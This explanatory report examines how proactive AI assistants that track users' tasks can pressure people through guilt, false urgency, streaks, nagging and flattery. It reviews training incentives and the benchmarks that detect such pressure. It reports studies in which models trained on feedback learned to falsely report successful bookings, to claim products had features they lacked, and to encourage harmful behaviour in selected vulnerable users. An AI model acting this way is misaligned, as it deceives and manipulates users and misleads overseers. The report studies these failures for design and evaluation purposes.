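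People also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. One participant offered to talk again after eight that evening, even though the character had just grabbed their arm.

Angry users may complain or cancel, which gives a company some reason to avoid clinging or threatening messages. That reason does not apply to the hint, which kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. A company that monitored only cancellations would not notice a problem. The HBS AI Institute's summary adds that people were less likely to stay out of curiosity if they saw the reply as manipulative, so recognising the tactic offers some defence.

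A task-tracking assistant could easily hint at a problem without naming it. "I noticed something about your tax form. Got a minute?" leaves out the one detail the user needs to decide whether to open the message. "Your form is missing a signature on page 3" is more useful and puts less pressure on them.

The result on guilt is less reassuring for assistants that track tasks. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt because participants had met the chatbot only minutes earlier and owed it nothing. A task-tracking assistant may have months of history with the user and a real broken commitment to mention. However, the study measured how long people kept chatting, so it provides no evidence that such messages get people to complete tasks such as filing tax forms.

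### False urgency and weak moments

Online shops often use countdown timers to hurry customers. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) reports that researchers found deceptive timers on 140 shopping sites, where the offers remained valid after they ran out. A timer makes an offer seem scarce, so people value it more, and it discourages them from stopping to compare.

The equivalent message from an assistant would be "Last chance to finish your tax form tonight!" The assistant could create false urgency this way without stating anything false. Friday was the user's own target, and the official deadline might be weeks later. Calling the form "two days late" treats the two dates as the same. An honest reminder would give the official date and the consequences of missing it. That could still feel urgent, but because of the tax office's deadline.

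Timing can put pressure on someone even when the wording is harmless. "Shall I book six o'clock tomorrow morning for the form?" is an ordinary question at lunchtime, but at eleven on Sunday night a tired user may agree just to end the conversation and wake up to an appointment they would have refused earlier. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) summarises research that found that fatigue and impulsive moods make deceptive designs more effective, and that people can fall for these designs even when they know about them.

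Those findings concern ordinary interfaces, which mostly reach tired users by chance. An assistant that can read a user's calendar and has records of when the user usually says yes could target those moments, even if its developers never intended it to.

### Streaks

A message such as "One more page tonight keeps your 23-day streak alive" threatens the user with a loss that the app itself created. Smashing Magazine's *Designing A Streak System* (2026) argues that loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, is probably the strongest force behind streaks. This is a designer's opinion, but experiments confirm that streaks affect behaviour.

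*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of "logged" streaks, which an app records and displays. The researchers also describe the studies in *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online magazine.

In one study, everyone completed four strength exercises, but the app told some participants that it had not logged the last one. Of those with an unbroken record, 66% chose another strength exercise over a different type, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Both groups knew they had done the same exercises, so the difference came from the record.

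Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a streak becomes a goal in itself, separate from getting fit or learning a language. A broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for it, and less when they could repair it. Almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to maintain or repair a streak.

A change at GitHub, a website where programmers share and work on code, shows how streaks can affect people outside an experiment. In May 2016, GitHub removed the counters showing each developer's current and longest runs of daily contributions, without announcing it. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) examined the records of 433,138 developers before and after the removal.

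After GitHub removed its streak counters, many developers abandoned long streaks. Weekend work fell compared with weekday work, and days with exactly one contribution became rarer. This suggests that some people had been working on days they would otherwise have rested, or making one small contribution to keep a streak going. The counters disappeared for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, but the sudden change makes the counters a likely cause.

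A streak for working on the tax form could have the same result, with the user opening the form every night, changing one line and closing it. The threat of losing the streak is also strongest when the user has the best reason to stop. If the user's daughter is ill, a long streak is still just as valuable to them.

The researchers advise companies to count streaks in weeks instead of days, avoid drawing attention to broken streaks and let people repair them. These changes would put less pressure on users, though the advice is also meant to keep customers using the product. Duolingo creates the streak that users can lose, then lets them spend its in-app currency on a "streak freeze" that protects it if they miss a day.

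### Asking again after a no

Suppose the user says they don't want to discuss the form this week, and the next morning the assistant writes, "Just checking in about the form again!" Designers call this nagging. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* describes it as repeated requests, often for something optional that the app's maker wants. People may start to think a request is compulsory if it keeps returning after they dismiss it.

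Nagging also works because users must make an effort to refuse each time, while software can repeat a request with almost none. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (Voigt et al., 2021) notes that repeated pop-ups may irritate people so much that they buy something just to get past them.

An assistant that keeps asking is more likely to get a yes eventually. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of giving in each time the assistant asks. The chance that they refuse seven daily requests in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so they have about a 52% chance of giving in within a week. If they do, the assistant's records would show only that they said yes. Real people may become more stubborn or more tired as the requests continue, so the true chance of giving in could be lower or higher.

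An assistant can reasonably repeat a question when the user has a new reason to reconsider. If the tax office brings its deadline forward, the user would probably want to know, even after asking the assistant to stop raising the subject. A message that says "just checking in again" offers no new reason and only makes the user refuse again.

### What reminders cost people who ignore them

Even polite reminders burden people who do not act on them. In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) measured this burden with the Danish charity DanChurchAid. The figures below come from their 2016 working paper.

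In the first experiment, 17,391 previous donors received an email asking for money. A week later, a randomly chosen half received a reminder if they had neither donated nor unsubscribed.

| Response | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Donated | 30 people (0.35%) | 46 people (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 people (2.14%) | 318 people (3.67%) |

Donations rose by about half with the reminder, although the evidence for this increase is fairly weak (p = 0.066). The rise in unsubscriptions is much clearer (p < 0.001). About eight extra people left the mailing list for each extra donor, which a charity would miss if it counted only donations and called the reminder a success. The second unsubscribe button in the reminder may partly explain the rise, although people still had to want to unsubscribe.

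To put a price on the annoyance, Damgaard and Gravert model what a message is worth to the person who receives it. In simplified notation, let v be how much better off someone is for donating, after subtracting the cost of the gift. Let r be the chance that they would have remembered to donate anyway, and a the annoyance of receiving the message. With the message, their expected benefit is v − a. Without it, their expected benefit is r × v. The message makes them better off only if

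**(1 − r) × v > a**

Someone who does not want to donate gains nothing from a reminder (v = 0), so each message leaves them worse off by the annoyance it causes (a). They will unsubscribe if they expect the annoyance of future messages to outweigh the value of any reminders they might welcome.

An experiment with about 43,500 people varied how many messages they expected from a charity. Among those told that the charity usually wrote once a month, 0.49% unsubscribed, compared with 0.30% of those told that it would write only once in the next three months. Donations hardly differed between the two groups. People were evidently unsubscribing partly to avoid messages they had not yet received.

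Damgaard and Gravert then calculated that, in their model, an annoyance cost of 12.95 Danish kroner ($2.35) per message would best explain these choices. This figure can be read as the amount someone would pay not to receive the message. The charity gained only about 1 krone per recipient from each reminder, after subtracting future donations lost when people unsubscribed.

The average recipient lost out because so few people donated, about 0.65% in the second experiment. By a rough calculation, each donor would have needed a benefit worth about 2,000 kroner (12.95 / 0.0065) to make up for everyone's annoyance, even if none of them would have remembered to give without the email. Their previous gifts had averaged about 190 kroner.

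The exact price is uncertain because it depends on a difference of a few dozen unsubscribers and on a model that assumes people plan ahead rationally and find every message equally annoying. It also comes from requests for charity. A reminder about a tax form could save the user a fine, so v may be much larger.

The same calculation still applies to assistants. A developer who counts only completed tasks will miss the annoyance of everyone who ignored the message. Counting the users who switch reminders off helps, but may still understate the annoyance. DanChurchAid's donors could leave the mailing list and lose little. Someone who pauses a dot also loses help they want, so they may put up with much more annoyance first.

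### Resistance to help nobody requested

Unrequested messages can also imply that the user is not coping. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested this by asking 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions they asked for help, and in others an unrequested message offered it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

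Participants rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence." Unrequested help from ChatGPT felt more threatening than requested help (2.70 against 2.37), and participants were less willing to accept it (4.91 against 5.43). Taylor's unrequested help felt about as threatening as ChatGPT's (2.83), but Taylor's requested help felt much less threatening than ChatGPT's (1.83 against 2.37).

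A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission helps. The average threat score was 2.47 when participants had requested help, 2.93 when the AI offered it and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when the AI produced a draft without asking. The difference between the last two was not significant. Adding "Would you like me to?" to an unrequested message may therefore do little for a user who feels criticised by the message, although it still prevents the software from acting without permission.

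These effects were small. In the first experiment, whether people had asked for ChatGPT's help explained less than 1% of the variation in how threatened they felt. Participants also only imagined the situation and reported what they thought they would do, so they experienced the implied criticism without getting any help.

In a randomised experiment with programmers, reported in *Need Help?* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues found significant benefits from a coding assistant that offered suggestions unprompted. Waiting for requests also has drawbacks, since many learners make too little use of the help available and do not know when it would be useful (TUM, *Should AI Ask First?*, 2026).

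Harari and Amir suggest making unrequested help less threatening by first praising the user's work, thanking them for earlier contributions and presenting the help as collaboration. This could make a useful offer easier to accept. But Hiniker and colleagues list excessive validation as a deceptive pattern, and an assistant that learned to flatter people before each request would be harder to refuse. If the tax-form user has done nothing since Monday, "You're doing so well with this!" is false and makes it more embarrassing to admit that they haven't started.

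## How training and business aims can favour pressure and dependence

An assistant may say "You're doing so well with this!" to a user who has done nothing, even though no developer asked for false praise. Developers adjust language models by scoring the models' responses, and a model can end up flattering people or making them feel guilty because such messages scored well.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Companies also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions of a product and keep the one with better results. Both methods favour whatever improves the measured results, including behaviour the developer would dislike if they noticed it.

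Suppose a developer sends 1,000 users a gentle reminder to file a form ("The form is still open. Shall I look up last year's figures?") and another 1,000 users one that uses guilt ("You promised yourself this year would be different"). The developer scores each reminder by how many people file the form within 24 hours.

| | Gentle | Guilt-laden |
|---|---|---|
| File the form within 24 hours | 400 | 460 |
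| Switch the assistant off during the next month | 30 | 120 |
| Still use the assistant after that | 970 | 880 |
| Extra tasks finished each later month, at 2 per remaining user | 1,940 | 1,760 |

The guilt-laden reminder scores 46% in the test, compared with 40% for the alternative, so the developer adopts it. It produces 60 extra forms once, but users then finish 180 fewer tasks in every later month. The test lasted only a day, so its results didn't include the people who left.

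Their departure makes the next result look better. Suppose only 24 of the 120 people who left had filed the form. Of the 880 who remain, 436 had filed it, or about 50%. A developer who measures only current users would see completion rise from 46% to 50%, although nobody's behaviour had improved. To avoid this mistake, the developer has to keep counting everyone who received the message, including those who left.

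Other scores would favour other habits. An assistant scored on how often users reply may learn to end every message with a question, and one scored on approval may learn to tell the user that the form can wait. Counting return visits is the most likely to favour dependence. If the assistant helps a user so well that they start checking their own diary on Sunday evenings, they need it less and the score falls.

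### What models have learned from users' feedback

Outsiders cannot see which scores shape Dots or Muse, so the evidence comes from research models and other products. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The team trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

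In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use or violence with a chatbot therapist. The researchers made just 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with almost everyone else. It identified them from background details, some of which implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though it could still do so without such obvious clues. A task-tracking assistant could have much better clues, such as the record of past responses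 that Alibaba's system keeps.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely reporting success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

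The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. Pressure that builds over weeks of reminders would require training over even longer periods.

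Meta has since trained on feedback from real users, with less alarming results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn more heart emojis. They gave hearts a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then compared both with a version trained without hearts.

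| Version | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Weight of 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Weight of 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Even so, the chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it sometimes said goodbye over and over, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

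Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on users' reactions therefore does not always make an assistant try to keep people from leaving, as some companion apps do. A tax-form assistant trained on hearts might instead send a warm farewell on Friday but fail to follow up on the form.

Meta has pursued engagement more directly in the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. In seven-day tests of the eight versions released after launch, seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and up to 19.4% on a measure of depth.

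Breadth is the average share of the test period in which users were active, so it falls if people leave during the week. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all, so a change that drove away casual users could raise it. Neither measure would show that a user felt pressured and left a month later.

The project also shows that pursuing engagement can improve a product in other ways. The characters broke users' instructions in 26.6% of replies at the start and 5.8% by the end. But Nie and colleagues judged the models on engagement, safety and instruction-following, which don't measure whether people benefited from the extra conversation.

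Longer conversations can be a bad sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Chatbots' false claims to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. These are correlations, and people who wanted a long conversation may have invited such messages. A system scored on conversation length would still be rewarded for producing them.

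### Why people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether approval is a safer score than engagement, as it might seem to be because users decide for themselves what they like. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much.

The researchers first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of the selected posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

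Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of such replies. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either took their side about as often as commercial models do or disapproved of their actions.

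In the third experiment, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

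People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% better and trusted the source more. They also rated their likelihood of returning for similar advice about 13% higher. A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore tend to choose the chatbot that made people less willing to apologise.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery doing harm and how much from criticism doing good. "Dependence" has a weaker meaning in the paper's title than in this report. Participants had one conversation and said whether they would return, but the experiments did not test whether they could manage without the chatbot.

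The commitments an assistant tracks are often promises to other people. If a user backs out of a promise to help a friend move house, an assistant trained to win users' approval might praise the user for protecting their time. The user would probably like that more than a suggestion to ring the friend and apologise.

### Training an assistant on simulated people

Developers of proactive assistants have a practical reason to avoid learning from real users. A new assistant needs many examples of welcome and unwelcome interruptions, but people may switch it off while it is still making mistakes. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated people to avoid this problem in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*.

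The training data came from 1,000 fictional adults whose ages, jobs and other details resemble those of the American population. A language model wrote a week of activities for each one. At many points in the week, the assistant proposed something, such as a reminder, and the simulated person said whether it was welcome and how they would have preferred it. This produced about 100,000 training examples covering when to interrupt, which subjects mattered, how much the assistant could do alone, how it should write and how it should adapt to the situation.

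After this training, a small model's decisions about whether to interrupt matched those of simulated users at about 82% of possible moments, up from 14%. The assistant then adapted to each person on their own device, using their ratings and whether they accepted, rejected or ignored its suggestions. In a study, 34 real people judged assistants in illustrated stories and more often preferred the personalised replies.

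This is a sensible way to avoid the worst early mistakes, and the system treats an ignored suggestion as a sign that something was wrong. But its adjustments fade unless recent feedback supports them. If a user complains about evening reminders and the assistant stops sending them, the user has nothing left to complain about, so the adjustment could weaken until the reminders return.

The main measure of quality is whether a message was well timed, unobtrusive, useful, relevant and respectful of the user's control. These are good criteria, but users can apply them only to messages the assistant sends, and each rating covers one message. A user might give every reminder full marks for a year and still lose the habit of checking their diary. Xuan and colleagues say their simulated results are not direct estimates of benefit to real users.

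Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed how far liking a reply can diverge from being helped by it. Their AI shopping assistant advised simulated customers, who could not see the full details of the products. The customers rated the advice, and the researchers separately calculated how well each customer had done:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacked the feature they needed scored −1.
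- A customer whose purchase had the feature scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

The score was 0.8 if the customer paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800. When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the score fell below zero. The assistant had learned to say that televisions had features they lacked.

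The remedy was to show the person giving feedback a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Both satisfaction and the customer's real benefit then rose, and the method also did better in a study with human participants. A task-tracking assistant could do something similar by asking about Sunday's reminder a month later, when the user knows whether filing the form that night avoided a fine or only made them lose sleep.

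Delayed ratings would still miss some dependence, because a person who can no longer plan a week alone may be sincerely grateful for every reminder, even a month later. Detecting this dependence requires a withdrawal test, which checks how well the person plans without the assistant.

### Whose aims the assistant serves

Better measurements help only if the provider wants to use them. The user wants the tax form done with little fuss, but the provider also wants the user to keep coming back, and messages that serve one aim may not serve the other.

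In 2025, Business Insider obtained guidelines from Alignerr, a firm helping Meta train customisable chatbots to message users first. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said the project would both "provide value for users" and help "improve re-engagement and user retention". In one sample message, a film-themed chatbot asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks.

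Meta also set limits. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reported that a chatbot could write only to people who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days. It could send one follow-up and had to stop if the person did not reply. It also had to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had raised them. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing such messages, according to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

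The limit of one unanswered message protects users, and it is stricter than the rules in some of the open-source companions. But it does not cover someone who answers "not now", and the tax-form user did reply, to say that their daughter was ill. Those rules applied to chatbots made for conversation, so they do not show how Muse handles reminders.

Advertising can also influence which commitments an assistant promotes. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Meta planned to use people's conversations with its AI to target advertising, which the company called a "natural progression" of its personalisation. Meta says this does not apply to Muse, but a provider that did use an assistant's conversations this way would profit more from some commitments than others. If a user mentioned wanting to run more, the assistant might often suggest new shoes and seldom suggest going for a run, which costs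 nothing.

People may also tell an assistant things they would not knowingly tell a company's staff. Fortune (2025) reported that contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. An assistant that stores users' reasons for missing deadlines would also hold facts about illness, money and family.

This matters most when an employer supplies the assistant. Suppose an employee says in a meeting that they will send the sales figures by Thursday. The assistant records this as an action item and asks about it on Wednesday. A colleague waiting for the figures could reasonably want that reminder sent, and many employees would welcome it.

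If a manager can read the record, however, "How are the figures coming along?" is more than an offer of help. The employee may worry that an honest answer will appear in an appraisal, and that the assistant has also stored the explanation about a sick child. This gives the employee a strong reason to write "nearly done". Mohr and colleagues' conditions for helpful accountability suggest a partial remedy, which is to tell employees in advance what the assistant records, who can read it and why. An employer could go further and let managers see whether shared work is finished, but not the conversation about it.

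This argument about employers is based on incentives rather than measurements of workplace assistants. But it is starting to matter in practice, because OpenAI now turns dots on by default in eligible workplaces.

### Whether annoyed users will leave

A company that pesters its customers may lose them, so competition should discourage the worst behaviour. Xuan and colleagues note that repeated bad experiences lead people to ignore proactive features or disable them. The Danish charity's reminder drove away more people than it persuaded to give. Dots and Muse compete for the same users, and Meta's limit of one unanswered follow-up suggests that the company understood the risk.

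But a company responds to users leaving only if it measures the departures and connects them to their cause. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues' study of replies to goodbyes, predicted that angry users would keep writing only briefly, because they would be defending themselves rather than enjoying the conversation. A seven-day test could count those angry messages as engagement and end before the users left.

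For competition to discourage pressure, users also have to recognise it. The hint in the goodbye experiments did not make people more inclined to quit, and Cheng's participants preferred the flattering chatbot. Companies have no competitive reason to remove a tactic that customers like.

People who depend on an assistant are the least able to leave it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which discusses chatbots used for mental health support, argues that attachment is a predictable result of designing for warmth and continued use, and that companies should not dismiss it as misuse. Some users became attached even though they knew that the chatbot was not conscious. Dependence on a task-tracking assistant may be more practical, because after six months it holds the user's deadlines and a rival would have to start without them.

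Harm to a small group of users barely changes the averages. Suppose an assistant puts severe pressure on 2% of its users and half of those pressured leave. In a test with 1,000 people in each group, that is 10 extra departures, which chance could easily produce.

When an employer provides the assistant, the person who receives the reminders is usually not the customer. An annoyed employee cannot cancel the contract, and the manager who can cancel it may see only that more action items are finished on time.

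## How pressure is detected in what assistants say and do

A manager cannot tell from a rise in completed action items whether an assistant helped an employee or wore them down. Someone has to read the assistant's messages to find out, because its code and prompts do not determine its exact wording.

Some researchers send models prepared prompts and score the replies. Others run automatic classifiers over real users' past conversations. A few recruit volunteers to talk to a model, then measure whether the volunteers' opinions or behaviour change.

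### Scripted tests

A scripted test, usually called a benchmark, gives every model the same prompts or scenarios, and another language model, called the judge, scores the replies. Developers can repeat the test cheaply on each new model before releasing it.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to dark patterns. The team defined six patterns, wrote prompts intended to provoke each one, and had language models generate more in the same style, for a total of 660 prompts. One pattern, "user retention", covers attempts to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. The team collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models, and three judge models checked every reply.

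On average, the judges found the pattern in 48% of replies, with rates of 77% for user retention and 13% for sycophancy. The prompts were designed to provoke such replies, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users meet them. The models tested are also now old. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about Gemini models promoting their own brand, which is a good reason to use several judges.

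DarkBench has no items on nagging. Kran and colleagues suggest that nagging could appear in mobile apps that send push notifications, and many people will use a task-tracking assistant through such an app.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests for good behaviour instead, such as encouraging users to learn and leaving important decisions to them. It uses 500 prompts for each of six behaviours. Every reply starts with 10 points, and the judge deducts points for faults. If a student asks for help working out an answer but doesn't want to be told it, a reply loses 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions, so a reply with both faults scores zero.

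The 25 models averaged about a third of the available points for encouraging learning and for maintaining social boundaries. On social boundaries, three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90%, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. A newer model can therefore score worse than an older one, which a developer will miss without repeating the test.

The social-boundaries test penalizes a model for claiming an ability it lacks, such as checking in with the user later. That rule was fair when chatbots could only reply. Dots and Muse can check in later, so a version of the test for task-tracking assistants would have to assess whether the user wants them to.

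To check the judge model, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for individual people's agreement with the average of the others. People differ a lot over what supports someone's agency, and a better judge model would not resolve those differences.

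### Longer conversations with simulated users

Both of those benchmarks score single replies. Their successors in 2026 use whole conversations, with a language model playing the user.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn dialogues each. GPT-4o played a user with particular weaknesses, and a hidden instruction set the tested model's main objective. A judge read each model's replies and the reasoning it wrote before them, then scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency.

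Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 of a possible 150 points for manipulation. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, so capability alone doesn't explain the scores. False urgency and emotional blackmail were uncommon, averaging less than 1 point out of 10. Encouraging dependency averaged between 2 and 3, and one form of flattery averaged more than 3. Checking only for threats and fake deadlines would therefore miss most of the manipulation this judge found.

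*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 809 measures from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. Each measure has three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models produces 48,540 six-turn conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10). At chosen points, the simulated user tries to make the model fail, for example by pressing it to make a decision for the user.

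The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests that looked for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests that looked for that. Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that some behaviour becomes concerning only through repetition. A six-turn test can catch a model that asks the same thing three times in one conversation, but not one that asks once a day for a week.

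### Tests that involve reminders

Separate benchmarks test proactive assistants, and some include reminders. *ProMemAgent* (2026) tests whether an assistant reminds people of things they meant to do later, and penalises missed intentions and unnecessary messages. Its judge is instructed to check that the reminder names the right action and the specific matter, and to allow any paraphrase, so a reproachful reminder such as "You promised yourself you'd do the tax form, and here we are again" would pass.

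*HALO* (2026) comes closer to measuring pressure because human evaluators grade each response for timing and intensity. Of the responses they rejected, 61.2% came too early or were too forceful. Among the rejected responses that were well timed, reminders tended to offer too little help, while actions tended to go too far. This suggests that a bare reminder such as "tax form!" may annoy people more because it is unhelpful than because it is pushy.

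Only one of these tests follows an assistant for more than a week. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes ten scenarios lasting 7 to 10 simulated days, with a clock, changing tasks and simulated users who react to the assistant. The researchers scored whether the assistant did useful work, scheduled it sensibly and stayed within what the user would allow.

The judge models were poor at detecting when an assistant overstepped, and their trust scores mostly followed how well it did the task. By contrast, in a companion study of 30 people, trust fell sharply after a single overstep, even when the work was correct, and later good behaviour didn't always restore it. A similar judge might well approve of a pushy reminder to file a form because the user filed it.

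| Test | What it scores at a time | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | One reply | Six dark patterns, including false friendship |
| HumanAgencyBench | One reply | Failing to support the user's own judgement |
| CogManip | Four-turn dialogue | 15 manipulation strategies |
| ImpactBench | Six-turn conversation | Harmful behaviour, or missing good behaviour |
| ProMemAgent | One decision about a reminder | Missed intentions and needless messages |
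| HALO | One proactive response | Bad timing, too much force or too little help |
| Proactivity-Gym (Oh and colleagues) | 7 to 10 simulated days | Poor work, bad scheduling or overstepping |

The tests for manipulation are short, and the one test that runs for days doesn't score appeals to guilt, false urgency or repetition after a refusal.

Developers report their own tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on self-harm, eating disorders and misleading users, but none of its section headings mentions dependence or pressure. Its main result on manipulation comes from a test of whether someone could use the model to run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2" threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too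 easy and its targets were simulated. Even a conclusive result would be little evidence of how the model treats its own users when it reminds them of tasks such as filing a tax form.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also reported on harmful manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying experiments with human participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

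### Reviewing real conversations

Automatic review uses past conversations, so it doesn't need simulated users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

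The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows any of this for certain, so the study rates "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead to disempowerment, as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | Example of a moderate case | Example of a severe case |
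|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion |
| Distorted value judgements | The user asks the AI whether they are a good person | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly asks what to do about significant matters | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. Distorted beliefs, the most common type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two types appeared in 0.01% to 0.1%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs among them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

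The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors": reliance on the AI, emotional attachment to it, treating it as an authority, and being in a vulnerable state. Conversations showed disempowerment potential more often as each factor became more severe. People with severe reliance consulted Claude before almost everything they did, and one summary includes the question "should I shower or eat first". These are correlations, and a crisis, for example, may lead someone both to rely heavily on an AI and to hand over decisions to it.

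Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that someone had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, for instance by sending a partner a message the AI had drafted. When users had come to believe something false, however, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

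The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, because the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed along with the model.

This method would miss some kinds of pressure even with more data. Most of the worrying conversations involved users who kept asking for approval or instructions, but a task-tracking assistant can pressure people who have asked for nothing. The message "You said Friday" is accurate, passes no moral judgement and makes no decision for the user, so it would probably rate "none" on all three scales. The study also judged each conversation separately, partly for privacy reasons, so it could not detect regret a week later or effects that appear only after the assistant is taken away.

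### Why most alarms can be false

Any automatic review has to find a few bad messages among a great many harmless ones. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 puts pressure on the user. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, which sounds very accurate. In 100,000 messages:

- 100 messages contain pressure, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 messages are harmless, and the detector flags 999 of them.

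Only 95 of the detector's 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct. If a company penalized its model for every flag, it would mostly be penalizing ordinary reminders. A journalist who counted every flag as a case of pressure would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

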